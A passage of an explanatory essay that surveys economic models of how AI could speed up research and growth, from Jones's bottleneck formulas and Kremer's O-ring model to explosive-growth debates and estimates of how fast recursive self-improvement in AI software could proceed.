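Machines with unlimited ability at their current tasks would make the laboratory's research 2.25 times as fast. The gain would be the same if machines stayed at today's ability but could do every task. To make research ten times as fast, machines have to take over about half of the tasks people now do, even if the machines have unlimited ability. The ability required falls quickly as machines take over more, to about 100 times today's level at 60 percent of people's tasks and about 10 times at 80 percent.

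Giving machines more tasks helps the laboratory only if they do them more cheaply than people. The table also assumes that every machine improves, although AI can't replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and has no effect on the rest, unlimited AI makes research 1.44 times as fast instead of 2.25 times.

Even the smaller speedup would be valuable. If productivity growth sped up by the same factor, it would rise from 1.8 percent a year to 2.6 percent. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

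The results depend heavily on θ. If people and machines start out equal and AI becomes unlimited at 90 percent of the tasks, a θ of −0.5 gives a gain of 1,000 times, compared with 100 times at Jones's value of −1. He takes that value from his study of research teammates, where it was the estimate for the median field, but people and machines may combine differently than human teammates do.

Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not grown nearly as fast. This is good evidence that calculation can't replace the rest of economics, but it doesn't show how strong the bottlenecks are. If calculation had been 5 percent of research spending, making it free would have sped up economics by 11 percent at a θ of −1 and 17 percent at −0.5, and nobody measures progress in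 economics precisely enough to distinguish the two.

### From pure mathematics to drug design

Jones expects AI to help most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking or happens on a computer, such as pure mathematics and software. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, even superintelligence might speed up research only modestly.

His talk compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets and a few to palaces. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has in effect labeled many of the doors by proposing about ten times as many stable materials as people had known of, but people still have to find out which ones are useful. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, which solves an early part of drug design but leaves many experimental steps.

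New tools can also create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall notes in her comments on Jones's paper that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but that people still do a high share of the research. AI's share of a field's tasks may therefore rise more slowly than we would expect from a list of today's tasks.

The breadth of the goal also matters. A treatment for one cancer is a single research problem, but a much longer healthy life requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions. The area with the slowest progress would limit the overall gain, just as the slowest task limits each project. Jones expects the same pattern across the economy.

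Researchers could measure AI's share of tasks field by field. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, splits the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best system completed 21 percent of them, though newer models have probably done better since. He warns against treating such scores like exam marks, because a rocket with 98 percent of its systems working may still not fly.

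### One faulty seal

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. Leaving out equipment and the size of the firm, expected output is:

output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

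Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. With ten tasks and a q of 0.95 for everyone, the product keeps 60 percent of its value. Raising every q to 0.99 brings this to 90 percent. With a hundred tasks, the same improvement takes it from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly increase the value of complicated work, which supports people who expect high returns from better thinking.

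Kremer assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. He also shows that the best workers end up together. Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.9, two have 0.5, and each product needs two people. Pairing workers of equal skill produces (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.06, while two mixed pairs produce 2 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.90. Kremer uses this to explain how small differences in skill between countries could lead to very large differences in pay.

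The ceiling in Kremer's model has a different cause from the one in Jones's. A worker can't do better than perfectly, so no q can exceed 1. Below that limit, raising any q by 1 percent raises output by 1 percent, however badly the others do their jobs. In Jones's model, the work done on a task can grow without limit, but it adds less and less to output while other tasks lag behind. Jones's laboratory can also buy more work on a lagging task, whereas Kremer's firm needs somebody better at it.

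If AI perfected nine of ten tasks that people had each done with a q of 0.9, output would rise from 35 to 90 percent of full value. The person doing the tenth task would then matter more, because raising their q from 0.9 to 0.95 would add 5 percentage points, compared with 2 before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that someone freed from one task has more time to do the others well. Automating one task therefore changes what the firm gains from automating the next, and the firm may do best to automate several at once.

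### Physical work that needs a surgeon's brain

Kording and Marinescu apply the idea of a ceiling to the whole economy by dividing it into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. They sort jobs by whether the work has to happen in person, not by how much thought it takes, so surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court all count as physical. In their baseline, 30 percent of workers are in the physical sector, close to the share of Americans whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs.

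Each sector has its own capital, and workers can move between sectors. AI replaces people fairly easily in the intelligence sector, so they crowd into physical work. In the baseline simulation, with a fixed amount of AI, wages first rise because more intelligence makes physical workers more productive, then fall as more people compete for physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

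They call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". It results from their assumed elasticity of 0.6 between the two sectors, and it disappears when they try 1.33 instead.

Output can still grow a great deal before it saturates. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2 in total output. If both sectors start at 1 and physical output stays fixed, unlimited intelligence raises total output to about 11 times its starting level. With the other weights they test, 0.35 and 0.1, the ceiling is about 5 times and 32 times the starting level. They chose 0.2 to illustrate how wages might rise and fall, not based on a measurement, so the model shows how a ceiling could arise but not how close the economy is to it.

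Their historical evidence doesn't establish this either. Information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, though the price of computing halved about every two years. This is consistent with saturation, but also with Jones's point that a machine can be extraordinarily good at a few tasks and leave people to do the rest. They also mention an American study of children with very high IQs that rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because they scored too low on its test. That is a good reason to doubt the test, but it gives little evidence about the value of more intelligence.

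### Which questions to give a genius

Even when equipment is plentiful, extra brilliance adds less if people are already working on the best questions. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an organisation that has to decide who answers which questions. It illustrates genius with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann and a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour. How far does the fly travel before they meet? Most people need to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles, but von Neumann instantly added up the infinite series of trips.

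In the model, questions lie along a line, and everybody knows the answer at one point on it. Routine workers guess from that answer, and their guesses get less reliable with distance, d. Beyond a distance q, they do better not to answer. (This q has nothing to do with Kremer's.) Geniuses can work out any answer exactly, but the effort rises with the square of the distance:

value of a routine answer = 1 − d/q, or zero beyond q

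value of a genius's answer = 1 − ηd²

Suppose q is 0.25 and η, the difficulty of creating new knowledge, is 2. At the known point, a genius adds nothing to what a routine worker would do. At a distance of 0.1, a genius adds 0.38, and at 0.25, where routine workers give up, 0.875. At 0.5, the far edge of the line, a genius adds only 0.5 because the work is so hard. An organisation with few geniuses should therefore give them the questions just beyond what routine workers can answer, and leave the hardest ones for later. If new knowledge is much harder to create, it can even be best to give geniuses questions that routine workers could have answered.

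Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited number of AI geniuses, which they assume are no more efficient than human ones. At first, the organisation leaves the routine workers where they are. AI takes over the nearer questions from human geniuses and also answers questions nobody had answered, while the human geniuses move to the most distant questions. Once the organisation can reassign everyone, AI also replaces routine workers, unless it is much less efficient than they are at some questions.

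The returns to genius fall as supply grows, because AI eventually works on questions where a routine answer was nearly as good. In the example, the first genius adds 0.875 per question, but another one near the known point adds almost nothing. The model makes genius look too useful because a genius never has to wait for an experiment. But the model also leaves out how answers become knowledge that others can build on, which makes genius look less useful than it is in science, where answering one question often makes the next one easier.

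### Ways around the ceiling

The tasks in Jones's model stay the same while AI improves, but laboratories can reorganise their work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken chain. Suppose AI can do three steps out of six. If they alternate with human steps, people must hand work to AI three times, but if they are next to each other, people need to do so only once. If AI learns a missing step between two chains, it joins them and can therefore save more work than that step contains. But when the steps AI can do are scattered, the gains are smaller than the number of steps would suggest, and the returns to better AI can fall before they rise.

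AI can also make experiments more productive without performing them. Suppose each test costs $1 million and one candidate drug in ten works, so a success costs $10 million on average. If AI chooses candidates so well that one in two works, a success costs $2 million. Jones's model holds people's productivity at their own tasks fixed, so his ceilings leave out this fivefold gain. This gain also has a ceiling, because a laboratory that tested only drugs that work would still pay $1 million for each success.

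Simulation could remove some tests. Amodei suggests that AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build models that predict more accurately how people will respond to a drug. Researchers still have to check these models against real animals and patients. The models are likely to help first where good measurements already exist, and much later for ageing, where results take decades.

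Jones's results partly account for the objection that people will shift their effort to whatever is scarce, since his laboratory moves its money to the tasks people still do. He leaves out research aimed at improving those tasks, which is where Coey expects firms to direct their efforts. Such research becomes more valuable as AI improves. In the laboratory where machines start with a third of the spending, a 1 percent improvement in people's tasks at first raises progress by two-thirds of 1 percent. Once AI is nearly free, almost the whole budget goes to people's tasks, and the same improvement raises progress by 1 percent. Jones accepts in his talk that after one bottleneck is solved, the others still limit progress.

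In the short run, the same shift could make the gains smaller than Jones's figures. He assumes that wages and equipment prices don't change, which is reasonable when one laboratory adopts AI. If every laboratory tries to hire technicians and buy microscopes at once, wages and prices will rise. Until more people have trained and factories have expanded, a budget will buy less of the work that AI can't do.

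## From more researchers to explosive growth

Benjamin Jones's formulas show how much faster AI could make a laboratory, but not how long the faster pace would last. That depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Economists describe this with an ideas production function, a formula that links the rate of new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge:

growth rate of A = c × S^m × A^(−b)

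A is the stock of ideas, measured by its effect on productivity, so doubling A doubles what the same people and machines can produce. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers of a given ability, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent m allows for duplicated effort. When m is 1, twice as many researchers find new ideas twice as fast. When m is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because some of them chase the same discoveries. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When b is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same rate forever. When b is 3 and m is 1, each doubling of A means that it takes eight times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

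Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also found that research effort was rising and output per researcher falling across industries, products and firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, explains that the paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, so the count includes spending on equipment.

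Chip density doubled about every two years, a several-million-fold increase over roughly 45 years. If m is 1, an 18-fold rise in research effort implies a b of only about 0.2 for chips. For the whole economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets m to 1 and b to 3, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. The two values of b differ so much mainly because chip density grows far faster than the economy. In both cases, research effort must grow about 6 percent a year to keep progress steady.

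### Four times the researchers

Suppose the fourfold increase in inventors that Bell and colleagues calculated happens overnight and quadruples research effort. The new researchers are as good as the old ones and have the laboratories they need. Before the increase, A was growing by 2 percent a year and research effort by 6 percent. Afterward, effort keeps growing by 6 percent a year from its new level. The table uses m = 1 and b = 3, and also shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in effort.

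| Years later | Growth, 4 times the effort | A, compared with no increase | Growth, 1,000 times the effort | A, compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1 | 2,000% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.21 | 7.7% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.33 | 4.4% | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 1.46 | 2.9% | 8.9 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.57 | 2.1% | 9.8 |
| Eventually | 2% | 1.59 | 2% | 10 |

Quadrupling the number of researchers immediately raises growth from 2 to 8 percent. But the larger group uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back. A ends up 4^(1/3) times as high, a gain of about 59 percent, which equals roughly 23 years of growth at 2 percent. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes A ten times as high, which equals about 115 years of growth at 2 percent, but growth stays above 20 percent for less than two years.

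The figure is 23 years because research effort growing at 6 percent a year would have quadrupled in that time anyway. The sudden increase brings that progress forward. A one-time release of talent, however large, changes the level of productivity but not its lasting growth rate, which in this formula is m/b times the growth rate of research effort.

Duplication affects how quickly the gains arrive more than how large they are. If m is 0.5, b must be 1.5 to fit the same history of 6 percent annual growth in effort and 2 percent in A. Quadrupling the researchers still eventually raises A by 59 percent, but A's growth rate only doubles at first, and the gains take twice as long to arrive.

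The 59 percent estimate is too high for the lost inventors because the United States also uses ideas from other countries. If a third of the researchers whose ideas it uses were American, quadrupling the number of American researchers would only double the total, and A would rise by 26 percent.

The United States has already had a similar but slower increase in researchers. EIG reports that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. According to the formula, growth would have been even weaker without the additional inventors.

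### Research effort that output can buy

A richer country can pay more of its people to do research, but it eventually runs out of people. AI removes this limit if it can do the research itself. The country can then spend some of its output on chips to run AI researchers, whose ideas raise output, so it can spend more on chips and do more research.

In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu argues that something like this happened before. On one reading of the historical data, which he credits to Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring model, larger populations produced more ideas, those ideas made it possible to feed more people, and growth sped up for thousands of years. Human populations can grow by only a few percent a year, but a population of AI workers could grow as fast as investment in chips allows.

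In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out when such a loop explodes. They distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

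Automating research alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. If machines do all the research but a fixed number of people still produce the goods, doubling A doubles output and, in time, the number of machines available for research. This leads to a Type II explosion only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly, with b below 1. When b is 3, doubling A doubles research effort, but maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much, so growth slows.

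If machines instead produce all the goods, including more machines, and new ideas keep arriving at a steady rate, growth is Type I because each improvement in technology makes the machines multiply faster.

If machines do both, the explosion is Type II, and even a b of 3 only delays it. Machines can then grow in number without more workers or new ideas, as long as they produce more than enough to replace those that wear out. Research effort grows fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and each new idea makes the number of machines grow faster.

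Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own results. Good ideas may be running low, which would limit AI even if it is better than people at looking for them, although AI may also cope better with the burden of knowledge. Physical laws can also hold back an essential task. Computers became about 10^11 times as fast between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations improved only modestly and face a limit on how much heat they can turn into work. AI could even slow growth if some research still needs people, because companies can't profit from paying them to do it if AI makes every invention obsolete almost at once.

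### Ninety-five percent

Growth can explode before machines do everything, but only if tasks can replace one another well enough. Aghion and colleagues show this for an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. (The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one.) In the notation used here, growth explodes if:

machines' share of research tasks > b × people's share of production tasks

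If b is 3 and machines do all the research, growth becomes explosive only if they also do more than two-thirds of production. If machines do the same share of research and production, that share must be above three-quarters.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, automating any share of tasks short of 100 percent is not enough for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and consider an economy in which machines have unlimited ability at 95 percent of tasks and can never do the rest. Output rises to about 3.6 times its previous level. At 99 percent, the same formula gives a factor of about 7. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

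These calculations keep workers in their original tasks. If instead people did all the work at the start and everyone then moved to the last 5 percent of tasks, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise about 72-fold but no further. Once machines take over the last 5 percent too, nothing in the model limits output.

Matt Clancy, the economist who debated Besiroglu in Asterisk, gives an example in which steady automation doesn't speed up growth. Every research task has to get done, each takes 1 percent more work every year because ideas get harder to find, and machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets about 1 percent more workers. This offsets the extra work, and growth continues at 2 percent. Explosive growth requires automation to go much faster or reach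 every task.

Besiroglu thinks it will go much faster. He argues that even if AI could never do 25 percent of tasks, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100. If AI is unlimited and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the weak-link formula gives a tenfold increase at an elasticity of about 0.4 and a hundredfold increase at about 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the increase is about sevenfold. A tenfold increase spread over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year, which counts as explosive even though it wouldn't last.

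Clancy answers that machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, without any visible change in growth. Conversable Economist makes the same point about electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers, none of which moved American growth away from about 2 percent for long. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did a narrow job and often needed costly changes to everything around them, while AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once.

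In 2023 Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance that growth would be at least ten times as fast for a decade once AI automated the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Their models were similar, and much of the disagreement was about how quickly automation would spread.

### Projecting past automation forward

Jones and Tonetti divide the economy into tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and use data to estimate how quickly machines have taken them over. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

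They then combine these shares with official data on output, pay and capital, and conclude that machines got better at the average task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Better machines mattered mostly because people kept finding new tasks for them. If machines had kept improving but could do only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more capital can't explain.

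The share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. This supports the view that tasks are weak links. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough to keep its share of income from falling, which fits an elasticity below 1. However, those computers could do only certain tasks, so this is weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers in any job.

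To project growth, Jones and Tonetti use an ideas production function in which output pays for research. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In their January draft, the 2060 gain was 19 percent. In the later version, whether machines can eventually do every task makes hardly any difference for 75 years.

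Jones and Tonetti's other projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In updated figures from May 2026, Charles Jones projects that growth will reach 13 percent in the faster case. Jones and Tonetti treat the two projections as extremes and expect actual growth to fall between them.

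The difference depends on the strength of the feedback. If output rises by 1 percent for some outside reason, research spending rises with it, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output by a further Φ percent. Each round adds less than the one before if Φ is below 1 and more if Φ is above 1, in which case growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the business projection and 2.06 in the computer projection.

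A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that even the cautious projection leads to very fast growth in the end. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, the lasting growth rate is:

lasting growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ) = 19 percent a year

The economy would take a very long time to get there, and the result depends heavily on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, halving the automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.57 and lasting growth to 1.3 percent, while increasing the rate by a tenth raises Φ above 1. Halving the rate also cuts the estimated lead of machines over people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A language model's judgement about which tasks machines did in 1975 isn't nearly precise enough to estimate the rate this closely, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". Their near-term projection is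 a reasonable account of what happens if AI spreads like earlier machines, but their model can't show whether it will.

### Aiming research at the last tasks

Coey expects companies to aim their research at bottlenecks, which a model with a single stock of ideas can't capture. For example, an economy might need equal amounts of two tasks, with research improving one by 8 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. Once the slower task becomes the bottleneck, output grows by 1 percent a year. If researchers are equally good at improving either task, and enough of them switch, both tasks could improve by 4.5 percent a year, and output could grow at the same rate.

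In Asterisk, Besiroglu makes the same argument about physical work. Once AI makes office work cheap, manufacturing and construction will take up more of what people spend, so investors will earn more by automating them. Clancy agrees that research follows such opportunities but points out that it always has. Rising wages gave companies more and more reason to automate over the twentieth century, yet growth didn't speed up.

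Clancy's point weakens Coey's objection, because the past automation rates in Jones and Tonetti's data already include companies' efforts to remove bottlenecks. AI would change the forecast only if it made those efforts more successful than before. It might, since an economy with plentiful AI researchers could put far more researchers on a problem such as robot hands. Some tasks may still not be automated, because they are technically hard or because people want another person to do them.

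Coey also suggests adding AI workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of people. AI may change the ideas production function too, by helping researchers combine earlier work (a lower b) or avoid duplicating each other's work (a higher m). A model with a single stock of ideas can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.

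Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts more weight on timing. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040 as a result. The post argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks. That holds for the shortage of workers, but the elasticity would still matter for anything else that stayed scarce, and the post predicts limits such as energy after 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

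How long it takes to automate physical work depends on computing power as well as hardware. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that replacing an hour of human labour takes ten million times as much computing for physical work as for mental work. In his example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, and machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to about 27. Bara calls his figures rough estimates, so the example mainly shows that a very large difference in computing requirements can mean a fairly short delay.

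Other recent models allow automation to overcome bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve with the data they gather, and if the returns to data don't diminish too fast, automation spreads to every task in the long run. This spread outweighs cost disease, even when tasks can't easily replace one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These results show that weak links don't rule out explosive growth, but not that real automation will be fast enough to produce it.

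### Does a larger population mean more innovation?

In his interview with Cowen, Patel said that Charles Jones had named population as the main input to his growth model, and inferred that a population ten times as large would bring explosive growth. Cowen replied that this was "far too much a one-factor model". He said the world's effective population, in terms of purchasing power, has grown a great deal, but many fields have not become more innovative.

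This is less of a problem for Jones's model than it sounds. With an m of 1 and a b of 3, a tenfold increase in researchers would raise growth to 20 percent at first, but growth would fall below 10 percent within two years, and A would end up only 2.2 times as high. A gradual increase would produce no such burst and would only keep growth steady as ideas got harder to find. Cowen's evidence therefore roughly matches what the model predicts, and Patel's version makes the model sound more explosive than it is.

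The model also implies that growth could slow, because the number of researchers can't keep growing faster than the population forever. If it grew by only 1 percent a year, A would eventually grow by a third of a percent a year. AI could then be very useful without raising growth above its usual rate. Charles Jones considers it pessimistic but possible that AI, like electricity and the internet, will only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

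Cowen's objection to the single factor is stronger. If research spending rose while scientists spent more of their time on paperwork, or while less able people joined them, output per researcher would fall even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. The true b would then be smaller than 3, and AI researchers of constant quality would do more for growth than calculated above. But if poor institutions caused the decline, they might also waste the AI researchers' work.

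A country whose research effort stopped growing for several decades would provide a better test. The formula predicts that the country's growth would slow if it couldn't use ideas from abroad, but few countries come close to being that isolated.

### Ideas that work and growth that lags

Research spending has risen but growth hasn't risen with it, and Bloom and colleagues infer from this that ideas are getting harder to find. The same pattern could also appear if each idea led to less growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on patenting by all American firms to examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

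Patents per unit of research input rose over the period, so by this measure ideas have become slightly easier to find. Firms whose patenting grew faster also grew faster in productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But average firm growth fell after accounting for patents. Something seems to be holding down growth across firms, whether or not they have new ideas.

Fort and colleagues don't identify the cause, but EIG lists some possible ones. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Slower growth in the labour supply has reduced the number of start-ups. Large companies may use political connections to protect themselves from competitors, and Italian research has linked such connections to less innovation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

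The patent data don't refute Bloom and colleagues, though. Companies may now file more patents for smaller inventions. A patent can also help its owner by taking business from a competitor, which adds nothing to overall growth. More importantly, much of an invention's value goes to other firms. If recent ideas are less useful to those firms, that would contribute to the general decline in firm growth without changing the link between a firm's own patents and its own growth. So "ideas are getting harder to find" and "growth is getting harder to find" may partly describe the same thing.

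EIG infers that millions of AI geniuses might not produce a productivity boom. Whether that is right depends on how the drag on growth works. If ageing or regulation takes 1 percentage point off growth every year, and AI raises the contribution of ideas from 3 points to 12, growth rises from 2 percent to 11. If the drag stops ideas from spreading beyond leading firms, it could take away most of the gain however many ideas AI produces. Fort and colleagues' results don't show which kind of drag is at work.

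## How fast AI research could speed itself up

AI research is the one field in which an AI system's work can directly increase the supply of researchers. A more efficient way of running a model lets a company get more AI labor from the chips it already owns and use that labor to look for the next improvement. People call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a software-only takeoff, AI improves through this loop from roughly human ability to far beyond it while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

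AI research could speed itself up without explosive growth of the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow AI capabilities from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Progress might therefore be fast in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer quickly, and stay slow in work with no such test.

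In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

### Eleven percent faster or nineteen percent slower

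Suppose AI does all the research, and its research effort per month rises in proportion to software efficiency, meaning how much AI research a given set of chips can do. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, all the research done so far, doubles once. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the company now gets through research twice as fast:

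time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before but 11 percent less time. At an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 19 percent more time. The first doubling in the table is assumed to take six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until efficiency is about 1,000 times as high |
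|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | Same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

At 1.2, the ever-shorter intervals add up to about four and a half years, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real software would hit a limit first. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

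Without duplicated effort, r is 1/b, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti's b of 3 for the whole economy gives an r of 1/3, which would make each doubling take four times as long as the last. A software-only takeoff is plausible only if b is much lower for software.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, which include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. These estimates are very uncertain, and one of the vision estimates has a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also come from years when companies were adding both chips and researchers, whereas in a software-only takeoff only the number of researchers would grow.

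### Four companies and two answers

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes compute. If better thinking can't easily replace that compute, a fixed stock of chips will limit progress however many AI systems a company can run as researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research compute and researchers can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution).

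If the elasticity is above one, the loop accelerates whenever r is above one. If the elasticity is below one, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually have set off an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how companies' purchases shifted as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

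When they measured compute as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers were good substitutes. When they adjusted for the growing size of the companies' best models, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that better thinking can't replace experiments at all.

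The same purchases can produce both answers, depending on whether we count computing power or experiments. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The quantity has risen by the square of the fall in price, which implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose the company's largest model now takes a hundred times as much computing power to train. An experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before relative to wages, and the company can run the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is zero.

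The right measure depends on whether tricks that work in small models also work in large ones. If they reliably do, raw computing power is the better measure. If they often fail at full size, the better measure is the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. More efficient algorithms don't increase that number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion.

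AI could ease the compute bottleneck by predicting the results of large experiments from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such extrapolation but assume its quality stays fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, the same chips could support increasingly informative experiments, so the bottleneck depends partly on cognition.

The data are too weak to show which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the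 wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but the results fall on opposite sides of one, the threshold that determines whether compute is a bottleneck in their model. The data cover only four companies, and wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together, so even a precise-looking estimate could reflect the wrong cause.

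### A scientist without a laboratory

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, much as other scientists need laboratories. If machine researchers became smarter but got no more chips, their good ideas might have to wait for testing, and they might produce less than their ability would allow, like the Fulbright fellows who returned to poorer countries.

Scientists who lost general equipment in laboratory disasters soon recovered. A single company short of compute is in a similar position, because chips are also general equipment that it can rent or buy. The industry as a whole couldn't recover as soon, because factories can't quickly make more chips for everyone. A takeoff that depended on new chips would also no longer be driven by software alone.

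Unlike human scientists, machine researchers also compete with experiments for chips. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running the researchers and running the experiments. More efficient software eases this conflict because the researchers need fewer chips to do the same thinking. But this can free only the chips that the researchers were using, so a company that already uses 90 percent of its research chips for experiments could increase its experiments by at most about a ninth.

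### Labour, compute and data

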